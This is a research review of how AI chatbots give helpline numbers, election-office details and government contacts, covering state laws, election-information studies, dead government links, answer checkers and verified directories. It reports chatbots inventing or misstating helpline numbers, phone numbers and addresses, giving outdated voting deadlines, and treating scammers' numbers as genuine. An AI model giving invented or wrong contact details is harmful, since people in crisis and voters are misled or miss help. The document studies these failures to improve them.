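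No study published in 2026 appears to have checked the helpline numbers that AI systems give across many countries and languages. Such a test could send the same message in each language, with and without a stated location, then confirm every number with the service it is supposed to reach. It would also need to record which languages each service answers in, since a caller may reach a local helpline where no one speaks their language.

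### Whether a wrong number is worse than none

Clinicians argue that a dead or foreign number can do additional harm, partly because finding another one takes effort. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at Stanford and a health technology company, told Hart that someone in severe distress may be unable to work out what went wrong and so may give up. Knysh and Pohrebniak make a similar argument from research on cognitive constriction, a narrowing of thought during a crisis that makes choices and extra steps harder.

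The second reason is that a failed attempt to get help may make the person feel worse. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Hart that an unsuitable referral could leave someone "even more dejected and hopeless", and hopelessness is a known risk factor for suicide.

There is some evidence that reaching a helpline is useful. Knysh and Pohrebniak cite a study of 1,085 suicidal callers to the US lifeline, whose sense of crisis and hopelessness fell during the call. Some of that improvement might have happened without the call, and Benson and colleagues describe the wider research on helplines as mixed. If the calls do help, people given a wrong number miss that benefit, as do people given no number.

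The claim that a wrong number is worse than none is a clinical judgement. None of these sources compares people who received a wrong number with people who received none, and it would be unethical to assign people in crisis to either group. Helplines could ask callers whether they had first tried a number that failed, but this would miss everyone who gave up. A wrong number may also sometimes help, if the suggestion to call prompts the person to look for a better one.

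The clinicians' concern does not justify withholding helplines. Golden objected just as much to telling people to search for help themselves. She recommended giving a few local options that the user can tap to call, text or chat. The experts Hart interviewed also wanted chatbots to ask for the user's location before giving a number. Asking takes an extra message, which could matter in an emergency, so a product that already has the location should use it. One sample reply in the study by Cantor and colleagues avoided asking by giving 988 for the United States and Canada and 111 for the UK, but this leaves out people in other countries.

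### What California and New York require

Marek Kotas, a co-author of the Polish study, says correct local emergency numbers are part of the "absolute minimum" for these products. The first state laws on companion chatbots require a referral but do not expressly require the number to be correct.

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) on 13 October 2025, and National Law Review gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The statute, *Business and Professions Code section 22602* (Public.Law), requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis service providers, "including a suicide hotline or crisis text line". Operators must also publish details of the protocol (California Board of Behavioral Sciences,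 2026).

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires an AI companion to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer the user to crisis services such as 988 (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The referral can also be to a crisis text line "or other appropriate crisis services" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*).

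A lawyer could still read this wording as requiring some accuracy. An invented number does not refer anyone to a crisis service provider, so an operator that supplied one would arguably fail to comply in either state. In New York, the word "appropriate" might also exclude a helpline that the user can't reach. These readings are plausible, but an explicit duty to give a working number for the user's location would be easier to enforce.

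The laws also give operators little reason to change the American default. A fixed message with 988 is correct for users in California and New York, and New York's statute names that number. An operator can satisfy both states by showing the same message worldwide, even though it sends users in London to the wrong service.

California's reporting rule will count referrals, as many of the studies do. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 22603* (2025), operators must report each year, starting on 1 July 2027, how many crisis referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year. A company would report the same total whether its 10,000 notifications gave a working number or a dead one. Operators must also report their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. If the state also asked for the exact text of the notification, an official could check the number by calling it.

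Mitrani writes in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations of the law. The law covers systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalised conversation, so a shopping assistant such as Rufus would probably fall outside it, even if it gave a suicidal customer an invented helpline number.

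## Election offices and polling places in the United States

The United States has no single election office. States set the rules, and county and local officials carry out much of the work. A voter's polling place depends on their street address and can change between elections. A chatbot has to pick the right office out of thousands or send the voter to an official page that identifies it. In tests from 2025 and 2026, chatbots often answered correctly without mentioning the official site.

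### The 2024 test

Early models often named the wrong place. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes a January 2024 workshop where more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 voter questions to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. Most raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful.

Seven teams each asked where to vote in a zip code they knew. Gemini got six of the seven wrong. For a Phoenix zip code, it gave a long list of outdated polling places, many of them outside the area. Elsewhere, it listed addresses that were not polling places in the zip code. For 19121, a mostly Black neighborhood in North Philadelphia, its answer was that no voting precinct had that code. Mixtral gave the wrong email address for the Los Angeles registrar and a dead link for registering to vote in Nevada.

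GPT-4 did best on these questions because it declined to list polling places and instead gave correct links to official resources. OpenAI had promised that same month to send voters to CanIVote.org, but none of GPT-4's answers mentioned the site. The testers used the interface for outside developers, so they may have missed referrals that the public would have seen. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" for that reason and said that its consumer chatbot had directed users to official information in most replies to the same prompts.

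Chatbots later became more willing to discuss elections. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's July 2024 test, Gemini declined or redirected about half of the questions. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude had become more open to questions about the midterms. A chatbot usually names an office when it declines to answer, but may not name one when it answers.

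### Correct answers that leave out the official site

States United, a US nonprofit that supports state election officials, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews twice for *AI and Elections*, published in August 2026. In September and October 2025, it collected 497 responses in six states to three basic questions: how to register, when the primary was and when the general election was. It found factual errors in 15 of Google's responses (6.9%) and 23 of ChatGPT's (8.2%).

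In January and February 2026 they collected another 402 responses in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. This time they also asked about voting by mail, polling places, candidates and vote counting. They found no factual errors.

The second round's count of zero errors covers only the written answers. Google changed its format during that round, and many of its responses were bare lists of links, which contain no statement that could be wrong. The published percentages and link counts are consistent with 160 answers from ChatGPT, 81 written summaries from Google and 161 lists. Even with no errors in 241 written answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or higher if answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The improvement is still real, since the first round produced errors on easier questions.

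Many of these accurate answers did not refer the voter to an official source. The state's election website was mentioned in 39.4% of ChatGPT's responses and 55.6% of Google's written summaries. A voter who asked how to register could get the correct steps without the address of the registration page.

Questions about candidates had the worst results. ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, partly because Arizona had at least nine declared candidates and filing was still open. The state's filing records would have shown who was running, but answers about candidates almost never linked to a state election site. ChatGPT's answers about governor's races cited Wikipedia 5.6 times on average.

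### Why polling-place questions did better

When the researchers asked for the closest polling location in a state, ChatGPT mentioned the official site in 88.2% of responses, compared with 33.6% for all other questions. Google's summaries mentioned it every time, compared with half the time for other questions. The polling-location results appear to rest on only 17 ChatGPT answers and nine from Google, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

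States United attributes the result to the lack of a voter's address in the question. Without one, the model could not match the voter to a precinct map, and the only responsible answer was to send the voter to the state's lookup tool. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves open what happens when the voter does give an address.

For an October 2026 test, the Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Of the more than 3,000 guides the chatbots produced, 48% did not say which congressional district the address was in. When the chatbots did name a district, they were wrong 22% of the time, according to Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*. About 41% of the guides therefore gave the right district (0.52 × 0.78).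 The 48% figure is the rate of missing answers, although Wilkins calls it an error rate.

Finding a polling place, like finding a congressional district, requires matching an address to a map. Including an address may therefore lead a chatbot to answer a question it would otherwise have referred to the state, without making it able to answer correctly. If so, the 88.2% figure is too high for voters who type in their address. Repeating the polling-place question with real addresses would test this.

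### Google's change to link lists

Around 2 February 2026, Google began to answer election questions with a single line of text above a list of links instead of a summary. The summaries had averaged 224.5 words in late January, and the new responses had nine. Google showed summaries again on some later days in February, and spot checks suggested that it kept showing them for other subjects throughout.

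States United reports that the share of Google responses mentioning a state election site then fell from 55.6% to 0%, as did the share with a direct link to one. But the study's own link counts show that Google was still sending voters to election offices. The lists had 9.6 links on average, compared with 3.7 in the summaries. They included an average of 1.6 state government links in a private browsing session and 1.9 for an account with a history of visiting election-skeptic sites.

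The fall to zero comes from how the researchers scored lists. A list has no text in which to recommend a site, so they gave it no credit for a mention or a direct link, whatever it contained. The zero therefore reflects the loss of explanation more than the loss of links.

That loss still matters, because a voter given ten links has to work out which one is official. The averages don't show how many lists had no state link, and a state government link may not lead to the election site. It would be more useful to measure what share of lists include the state's election site and how near the top it appears.

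The same scoring probably makes ChatGPT's referrals look rarer than they were. ChatGPT cited about ten sources per response, and across the second round 41.5% of all cited links led to state or local government sites. Some voters whose answer did not mention the state site could therefore have found an official page among its sources. Few would have looked, since people rarely click the links in AI summaries, so naming the official site in the answer is a much better referral than only listing it as a source.

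The reason for Google's change is unclear. When the researchers asked Google's AI about it, the answer listed accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search more monetizable. States United treats this answer as the company's stated rationale and criticises Google for it. But the answer is weak evidence of Google's motives, because a model can be wrong about its own maker, as Meta's assistant was about Meta's support number.

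### Questions about exceptions and recent changes

A larger test found many more errors. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), put 20 questions about each of ten states to six models in June 2026. Every question was asked in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 responses. For each state, 15 were ordinary questions a voter might ask, and five contained false or misleading claims.

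Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were either outdated or inaccurate, split about evenly between the two. Results varied widely between models.

| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 60% to 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
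| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are calculated from the drops the study reports. The study ran each question only once per model and language, so small differences mean little.

Many of the errors came from recent rule changes. Minnesota has allowed any adult US citizen to witness an absentee ballot since 2024, but the models' answers often still limited witnesses to registered Minnesota voters and notaries. In Arizona, voters whose signature did not match had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix it, but every model except Gemini gave an older deadline of five business days. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so a voter who relied on the older deadline could have waited until Tuesday 10 November, two days after the correct deadline of Sunday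 8 November.

DeepSeek relied most on old information, with 20% of its English answers outdated. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day itself.

Models also did worse when the user did not know what to ask. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked directly about this rule, models explained the signature check in 10 of 12 responses. Of 36 responses to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and only four explained the signature check. A link to the official instructions would help most in the other 32, because a voter who has never heard of the requirement can't ask about it.

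A wrong deadline is a different error from a wrong referral, but a good referral gives the voter a chance to catch it. The scoring reflected this, since an answer that raised an exception needing more detail earned the top mark only if it also referred the voter to the official state or county source.

The study does not show how often models invent contact details. It counted invented contacts as "inaccurate", along with invented deadlines, documents and requirements and anything else that contradicted the reference answers. That category made up 6% of English answers, so invented contacts were probably rarer. But the reference answers focused on rules, deadlines and procedures, so the analysts may have missed a wrong phone number in an otherwise correct answer. Some questions asked where to vote, for example in Harris County, Texas, or Oriental, North Carolina. The researchers offer their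 full dataset on request, so someone could check every office and address in those answers.

### The gap between English and Spanish

The share of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish, while the share of outdated or inaccurate ones was 12% in English and 18% in Spanish. Omissions accounted for nearly two thirds of the drop in accurate and complete answers. The models often got the main point right but left out a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of identification. Only 42% of the Spanish answers about whether a person could vote by mail in a given state were complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English.

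De la Fuente and colleagues found that literal translations blurred the difference between polling places and county election offices, which could send a voter to the wrong building. Someone who goes to the county office on Election Day may not be able to vote there, even though the address is real and the office handles elections.

Answers in Spanish also included fewer referrals. On the questions with misleading claims, models directed users to official sources in 81% of English answers and 69% of Spanish ones. About 3% of the English answers had no linked source, compared with one in six Spanish answers.

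Grok and GPT-5.5 referred users to reliable sources more than 90% of the time in both English and Spanish, so the gap between the languages is avoidable. Muse Spark did so only 42% of the time in English and 40% in Spanish. An AI model scored these answers, and analysts checked 5% of them. The scores did not reflect whether the source was in a language the user could read.

Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were Spanish-language pages. The figure doesn't separate cases where the AI system overlooked a Spanish page from cases where the election office had not published one. AI companies would have to fix the first problem, but election offices would need translators to fix the second.

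### Why one study found no errors

States United found no errors in early 2026, while ISD found many in June, and the choice of states does not explain the difference. ISD deliberately chose states with recent rule changes or controversies, but its ten included Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, the three that States United covered. In ISD's test, 16% of the answers about Pennsylvania were outdated or inaccurate, and no model got more than 70% of the Arizona questions fully right.

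The two studies differed more in their questions. The earlier study asked the same basic questions in each state, such as when the general election was. ISD wrote about half of its ordinary questions for a particular state and often asked about exceptions, such as what happens to a mail ballot with a missing date. A federal court had ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania could not reject a ballot for that reason alone. When asked whether voters would hear about mistakes on their ballots, all six models missed this ruling in at least one language.

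ISD also used a stricter standard. It counted an answer as inaccurate if the answer presented a conditional outcome as automatic, and it used reports on court cases and new laws in addition to official websites. The earlier study checked claims against official state websites, so a chatbot that copied an outdated state page would pass that check but could fail ISD's.

The choice of products also mattered. The earlier study tested only products from OpenAI and Google, whose models came first and second in ISD's test. ISD also reached five of its six models through developer interfaces rather than the consumer versions.

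The two results are therefore compatible. ChatGPT and Google are now fairly reliable on standard questions, but much less reliable when a voter has moved, lost an ID or made a mistake on a ballot. ISD's figures are the better guide for those voters, who also most need to reach the right office.

### Evidence from the November 2026 midterms

Tests closer to the election produced similar error rates. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned a study that put common Google searches to seven AI products. Gardner, the group's founder, reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have led a voter, for example, to miss a deadline or skip a required step.

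Those figures are close to ISD's 12%, even though the questions and products differed. Error rates again varied widely by product. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three voting answers, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR report, cites the example of Claude giving registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

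In interim results from before Election Day, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Gardner gives no separate rate for wrong polling places or office contacts.

Schaul and Duncan report that in the Washington Post test, the chatbots often took false information from websites that appeared to be AI-generated. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for outside election data, but their chatbots still made serious mistakes. For example, ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri that was not on the ballot.

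How many voters met such errors depends on what counts as using AI. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults said they were asking chatbots about the 2026 elections, most of them about candidates or issues. The Post cites another survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The 8% leaves out people who only read the AI summary above their search results, as 60% of adults say they do. None of the tests followed real voters, so nobody knows how many missed a deadline or went to the wrong place because of a chatbot.

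### Stale pages on official sites

A chatbot that relies on official sources can still give wrong information if those sources are out of date. Government sites supplied 60% of the citations for ordinary questions in ISD's test. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to look for old pages, outdated PDF files and material from past elections that is still online. A search tool can find the last election's list of polling places as easily as the current one, and both carry the county's name.

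The gap between models' scores can help show when the sources are at fault. On the Arizona questions, the best and worst models were only 23 percentage points apart, and nearly all the models gave the same outdated deadline, which suggests that current information was hard to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so the information was available to a model that could find and understand it.

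This evidence is indirect. The two most accurate models were GPT-5.5, with 95% of its citations going to government sites, and Gemini, with 38%, so the share of official sources does not predict accuracy. An election office could test the effect of a stale page by correcting it and asking the models the same questions again a few weeks later.

AI models do worse when they answer from memory than when they search, even though a search may find an outdated page. When a model cited no source, a third of its answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten of its answers in Spanish were.

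Election offices often lack the staff to monitor both AI answers and their own sites. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that these offices need more resources and better coordination with AI companies. Linking to official sites in AI answers would be simpler and would help in the meantime. States United recommends that every answer to an election question include a direct link to the state's election website, and Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology made a similar case to CyberScoop for linking to voter registration pages.

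An AI company would need only about 50 links to state lookup tools, far fewer than the number of polling places in the country. Ordinary software could add the links, as Claude's interface adds a banner for voters. The state's tool would then match the voter's address to a polling place. Someone would still have to check the links whenever a state redesigned its website.

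## Government pages and offices that move or change name

A chatbot can copy an official web address exactly and still send the user to an error page, because agencies delete pages, merge offices and replace whole websites. Comparing the answer with its source won't reveal the problem if the source is out of date too.

### Dead links in answers about the HPV vaccine

Laily, Schwab-Reese and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, tested ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Docus, a paid health chatbot. Posing as 22-year-olds, they held two conversations with each chatbot between 22 and 28 February 2025 and asked 21 to 24 questions each time. They found no fabricated links, but some links led to "Page Not Found" errors, most of them on the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention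 (CDC), the US public health agency.

The researchers opened the links "several weeks" after the conversations, but they don't give an exact date or say how many links were broken. They suggest that links that worked in February had stopped working by then because the CDC had restructured its site under directives from the new administration. However, the news reports they cite about removed federal pages appeared in the first half of February, before the first conversation, so some links may already have been broken when the chatbots gave them. When asked, three of the four chatbots gave dates between October 2023 and October 2024 for their latest information, which would be too early to reflect the removals.

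The finding that no links were fabricated is also less certain than it sounds. The researchers checked links by hand, but the paper doesn't mention looking up the dead ones in a web archive. Models working from memory often invent page addresses on real domains, and an invented address on the CDC's site would have produced the same error as a deleted page. Neither link works for the user, but the CDC can redirect visitors from a page it has moved, while it can't anticipate every address a model might invent.

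A few of the working links led to pages on the wrong topic. When asked about HPV vaccine safety, ChatGPT linked to a page on feminizing hormone therapy, and Docus linked to a study about measles vaccination.

### How quickly government pages disappear

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) examined about 500,000 pages from US government websites as they stood in spring 2023. In a random sample of the 42 million links on those pages, 6% led to pages that no longer existed, and 21% of the government pages had at least one such link. The rates were highest on city government pages. The study counted only error codes that definitely mean a page or its server is gone, so the true rates are probably higher.

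These figures count dead links on surviving pages, not how often government pages vanish. Once a web editor repairs a link, it drops out of the count, but the old address may remain in a model's training text for years. Pew Research Center measured disappearance over time only for the web as a whole. About one in five pages collected in 2021 were gone two years later, and 38% of pages from 2013 were gone after ten years. If official pages vanish at a similar rate, a model with two-year-old training data would have learned many addresses that no longer work.

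Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* reports that the Wayback Machine has saved only roughly 15% of the dead pages in the Pew study, which is another reason to treat counts of fabricated links with caution.

### A complaints portal that changed its name

On 1 January 2025 India launched e-Jagriti, an online platform for consumer cases. According to PIB, the government's press office, the platform absorbed several older systems, including e-Daakhil, which consumers had used to file complaints since 2020. By July 2026 people had filed more than 229,000 cases on e-Jagriti, according to IANS's *e-Jagriti platform digitises entire lifecycle of consumer complaint* (2026).

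In March 2025, PIB published a document that still presented e-Daakhil, the old name, as the place to file a complaint and mentioned e-Jagriti as a further improvement. A search tool that ranked recent official sources higher could have picked this document and given the user the old name.

The instructions for the consumer-complaints chatbot in *HalluDetect* also use the old name, telling the chatbot to guide people through e-Daakhil, although the paper lists sources consulted in October 2025, nine months after the change. This matters less to users if the old portal forwards them to the new one.

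### Checking answers against supplied documents

The *HalluDetect* project also built an automatic checker for the chatbot's replies. For each reply, the checker retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot used. A model lists statements that neither the documents nor the conversation supports. It then scores each statement for severity from 1 to 5 and discards those below 4.

In one example, a user asked about consumer courts in Tripura. The chatbot named a state commission in Agartala and gave two phone numbers for it. Neither the commission nor the numbers appeared in the documents, so the checker gave the commission a 4 and the numbers a 5. It also flagged the chatbot's offer of further help, but scored that a 1 and dropped it.

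The checker's instructions describe the documents as "the absolute truth". The human graders assessing its work also had to count any unsupported phone number or address as an error, "even if they are factually correct". This is a reasonable way to catch invented numbers, but it gives the wrong result when the authority has changed and the documents haven't. If the documents mention only e-Daakhil, the checker should, under these instructions, accept that name and flag e-Jagriti's web address as a serious error.

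In 115 conversations between the chatbot and legal experts, the better of two versions of the checker caught 94% of the errors, but only 54% of the statements it flagged were errors. The paper gives no separate figures for contact details, but it describes a false street address for Air India's Bangalore office that the checker missed.

The researchers also tried to prevent such errors. They told one version of the chatbot to give an organisation's contact details only if the documents contained them, and otherwise to say it didn't have them and suggest how to find them. Errors of all kinds fell only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.77 per reply. When a second model edited the drafts, the rate fell to 0.45. The checker itself counted the errors. Each version had only about 30 simulated conversations, so the drop from 0.82 to 0.77 could easily be chance.

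### When a fixed helpline number changes

The checker never counts the number of India's National Consumer Helpline, 1800-11-4000, as an error because the chatbot must print it in every reply, according to the graders' instructions.

A fixed number gives the user a way to reach a person even when the search finds nothing useful, and a developer can test it with a single call. But in this design the number is part of the model's instructions, so the model still has to copy it. One of the checker's rules exempts consumer helplines in general, so a miscopied digit might go unnoticed. Having ordinary software add the number after the model finishes writing would avoid that risk.

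The number is still official, but a newer one is gradually replacing it. The Department of Telecommunications' *Allocation of short code 1915 for National Consumer Helpline* (2022) records the newer number, 1915, which is shorter and easier to remember. The National Consumer Helpline's *Contact Details* lists both numbers, but the menu on the helpline's website shows only 1915. One version of Vikaspedia's *State Consumer Helplines*, a list on a public information site, gives 1800-11-4000, 14404 and the "new" 1915, while another gives only 1915.

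If the helpline closed the older line and nobody updated the chatbot, every reply would contain a dead number and the checker would not detect it. An outdated fixed number could therefore mislead far more people than a model that invents numbers in only some of its replies.

Updating the number is also difficult because it appears in five sets of instructions: two for versions of the chatbot and one each for the editing model, the checker and the human graders. If a developer changed only the chatbot's instructions, the checker might flag the new number and still exempt the old one. It would be safer to store the number once, have both the chatbot and the checker read that record, and call the number regularly to check that it still works. The helpline could also protect users by forwarding calls from the old number, as the US suicide lifeline does.

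### Tests of public-service chatbots

The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, answers only from guidance on the GOV.UK website. Its developer, the Government Digital Service, released it in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 (*GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). In two earlier pilots, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Many of the remaining failures were answers to only part of the question.

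The 90% figure doesn't show how many links, phone numbers or office names were right. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging answers, including factual accuracy and completeness, but none specifically for contact details. It also says that improvements to the model's instructions and data format help the model avoid "hallucinated hyperlinks", but gives no error rate from before or after those changes.

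The system has a good defence against outdated pages. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of how the tool works, explains that the publishing system sends a new copy to the chatbot's search index whenever someone publishes or updates a page. The government can arrange this easily because it runs both the website and the chatbot. But this process doesn't help when an office moves and nobody edits the page.

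Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes an introductory screen that encourages people to check answers through the linked guidance. A user who does so can find out that the model misread a page, but not that the page is out of date.

To protect personal data, GOV.UK Chat also rejects any question that contains a phone number or email address. Someone who receives a suspicious call therefore can't enter the number and ask whether it belongs to the tax office. This restriction may do little harm, because other assistants have readily described scammers' numbers as genuine.

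Some pilot users wanted to speak to an adviser with access to their records. The Government Digital Service is working on a way to transfer these users to a department's staff within the same chat. If that works, they will not need a phone number.

The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, took part in a broader test of general-purpose models. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, used an AI model to write 22,066 questions and expected answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, covering subjects such as benefits, tax and immigration. They tested 11 models on parts of this collection. Software split each reply into separate claims and compared them with the expected answer. The score combines precision P, the share of the reply's claims that the expected answer supports, with recall R, the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, up to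 a maximum of 1:

score = 2PR/(P + R)

Without worked examples in the prompt, the models' average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. But the researchers had adjusted the expected answers to avoid unnecessary referrals to other authorities, which makes the benchmark a poor test of referrals. Suppose an expected answer contains eight facts, and a model gives all eight and adds an office and its phone number. Only eight of its ten claims have support, so precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and the score drops from 1 to 0.89, whether the office and number are right or wrong.

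Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that GOV.UK changes constantly and that their expected answers started to go out of date almost as soon as they released them. Until they update the collection, a model that gives an agency's new name could lose points because the expected answer still uses the old one. They are developing a way to update the answers periodically.

A smaller American audit did look at where the links led. In summer 2025 Citizens Count, a New Hampshire nonprofit, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and other tools about state laws and elected officials. Its director, Anna Brown, writes in Business NH Magazine that the tools linked to third-party bill-tracking sites and never to the state legislature's own website. ChatGPT also named Annie Kuster as a current office-holder after she had left Congress, so a constituent looking for help could have written to the wrong person. Brown doesn't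 say how many questions the group asked, so her article provides examples but no error rate.

### What agencies can do

The Open Data Institute recommends keeping AI answers tightly focused on authoritative sources such as GOV.UK. That makes it more important for agencies to keep their pages current and their old web addresses working.

When an agency moves a page, its server can redirect anyone who requests the old address to the new one. Like call forwarding, this works wherever the user found the old address. Agencies already do this often. In the Pew study, 16% of the links on government pages redirected, and among links to other sites the share was 39%. Since 86% of the links were internal, about 12% of the internal ones must have redirected, roughly twice the share that were dead. Some of those redirects were probably only technical changes to the address, such as a switch to a secure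 connection.

A redirect helps users only if it leads to the right replacement. If an agency redirects every old address to its home page, a link checker will count the links as working, but users will still have to search for what they need. If an agency removes information without replacing it, there is no useful page to redirect to.

Removing superseded pages stops search tools from finding them, but it also breaks every existing link to them, so agencies should add a redirect when they remove a page. The public may still need old press releases as a record. A notice at the top with the office's current name and a link would keep the record without misleading anyone. Such a notice would have helped on the March 2025 document about e-Daakhil.

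Dates can help a search tool choose between two versions if they show when someone last confirmed the details. An ordinary "last updated" date may only mean an editor fixed a spelling mistake. GOV.UK Chat uses information about each page, including its type, to favour current and relevant material. The Government Digital Service reports better answers after a series of changes but doesn't report the effect of this one separately.

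Agencies can also publish contact details with machine-readable labels that identify the office's name, its phone number and the area it serves. Schema.org, a widely used set of labels for web pages, already includes labels for all three. Software could then copy the number from a labelled field instead of interpreting a paragraph or a PDF. Brown suggests that New Hampshire's old technology and heavy use of PDFs may explain why AI tools overlooked the legislature's site, but the audit didn't test this. A 2025 bill to study the state's public data sources failed in the state senate.

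Redirects have the firmest basis of these four measures because browsers follow them automatically. None of these studies compared AI referrals before and after an agency added redirects, dated its pages, removed old ones or labelled its contact details. Labels would be easy and safe to test. An agency with several hundred local offices could add them to a random half of its office pages, wait a few weeks, then ask several chatbots for every office's phone number.

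## Verified directories and how accurate they are

Copying contact details from a verified directory rules out invented numbers. It also rules out numbers planted by fraudsters, unless a fraudster gets one into the directory. The accuracy of the details still depends on who maintains the directory and how often they check it.

### How a lookup works

Suppose someone writes, "I've just moved to Riverton. Where do I vote?" The model turns this into a short request containing the need (a polling place) and the location (Riverton, with its state). Software searches the directory for a record that matches both, then inserts the number and link into a gap the model left in its answer. The model can write the sentences around the number but can't change a digit. If no record matches, the software can give the state election office instead, or show a message that it has no number.

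A useful record holds more than the number itself.

| Field | Riverton's entry | Problem it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Riverton elections office | A number that belongs to another body |
| Area served | Riverton, with its county and state | The office of another Riverton |
| Hours | Weekdays, 9 to 5 | A call to a closed office |
| Languages | English and Spanish | A call that nobody can understand |
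| Date last checked | 12 October | Reliance on an old entry |

Even with a verified directory, errors can enter in four ways. The model may misread the need or the place, the record may be out of date, or the model may answer from memory because it doesn't recognise that the question calls for a lookup. Small failure rates add up. In an invented example where the failures are independent, if the lookup runs for 95% of questions, the model gets the need right 98% of the time and the place 97%, and 95% of records are current, about 86% of users get the right number (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95).

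The closest published figure for the first step, running the lookup, is for web search. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked two Claude models more than 600 questions about the US midterms to see whether they would run a search. Opus 4.7 did so 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. If models skipped directory lookups as often, 5% to 8% of questions would bypass the directory. Software can limit the damage by removing any phone number that didn't come from a directory record, though the user then gets no number.

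### Democracy Works and its election data

The main American example is Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit that collects voting rules, dates and locations from state and local election offices. The country's roughly 10,000 election jurisdictions publish this information in different ways. According to Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026), its staff do the research themselves and standardize the results. Other companies' software can then request the data through an API, an interface between programs.

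Each record has a code for the area it covers. The code starts with the state and narrows to a county, town or school district. If two towns in one state share a name, the code can include the county to tell them apart. Records are also labeled "complete" or "incomplete", and the software receives only complete ones unless it requests the others. The "complete" label shows that the staff have finished gathering and checking the data, but not when they finished.

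According to Democracy Works' documentation, version 1.0.0 of the API supplies addresses and phone numbers only for state election authorities. For local offices, it can link to the state's lookup page. Llama 2 confused Medford's elections office with the Electrical Department. With the API, a Medford voter would have received a link to the lookup page instead of the clerk's number. That is slower than getting the number directly, but the state, rather than the model, would have matched the voter to an office.

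Democracy Works' *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* advises developers to ask for the user's state first, request live data and not store responses for long. It also recommends that the model not paraphrase the data and that it decline to answer if no authoritative record exists.

Perplexity's 2024 election hub supports the warning about paraphrasing. The hub used data from Democracy Works and the Associated Press, but *Voter's Helper*, an article published a week after that year's election, reports errors in its AI-written summaries, some of which failed to mention Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s withdrawal from the presidential race. Perplexity later fixed many of the errors. The summaries also drew on other sources, so the errors don't show that Democracy Works' records were wrong.

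### From a banner to a direct answer

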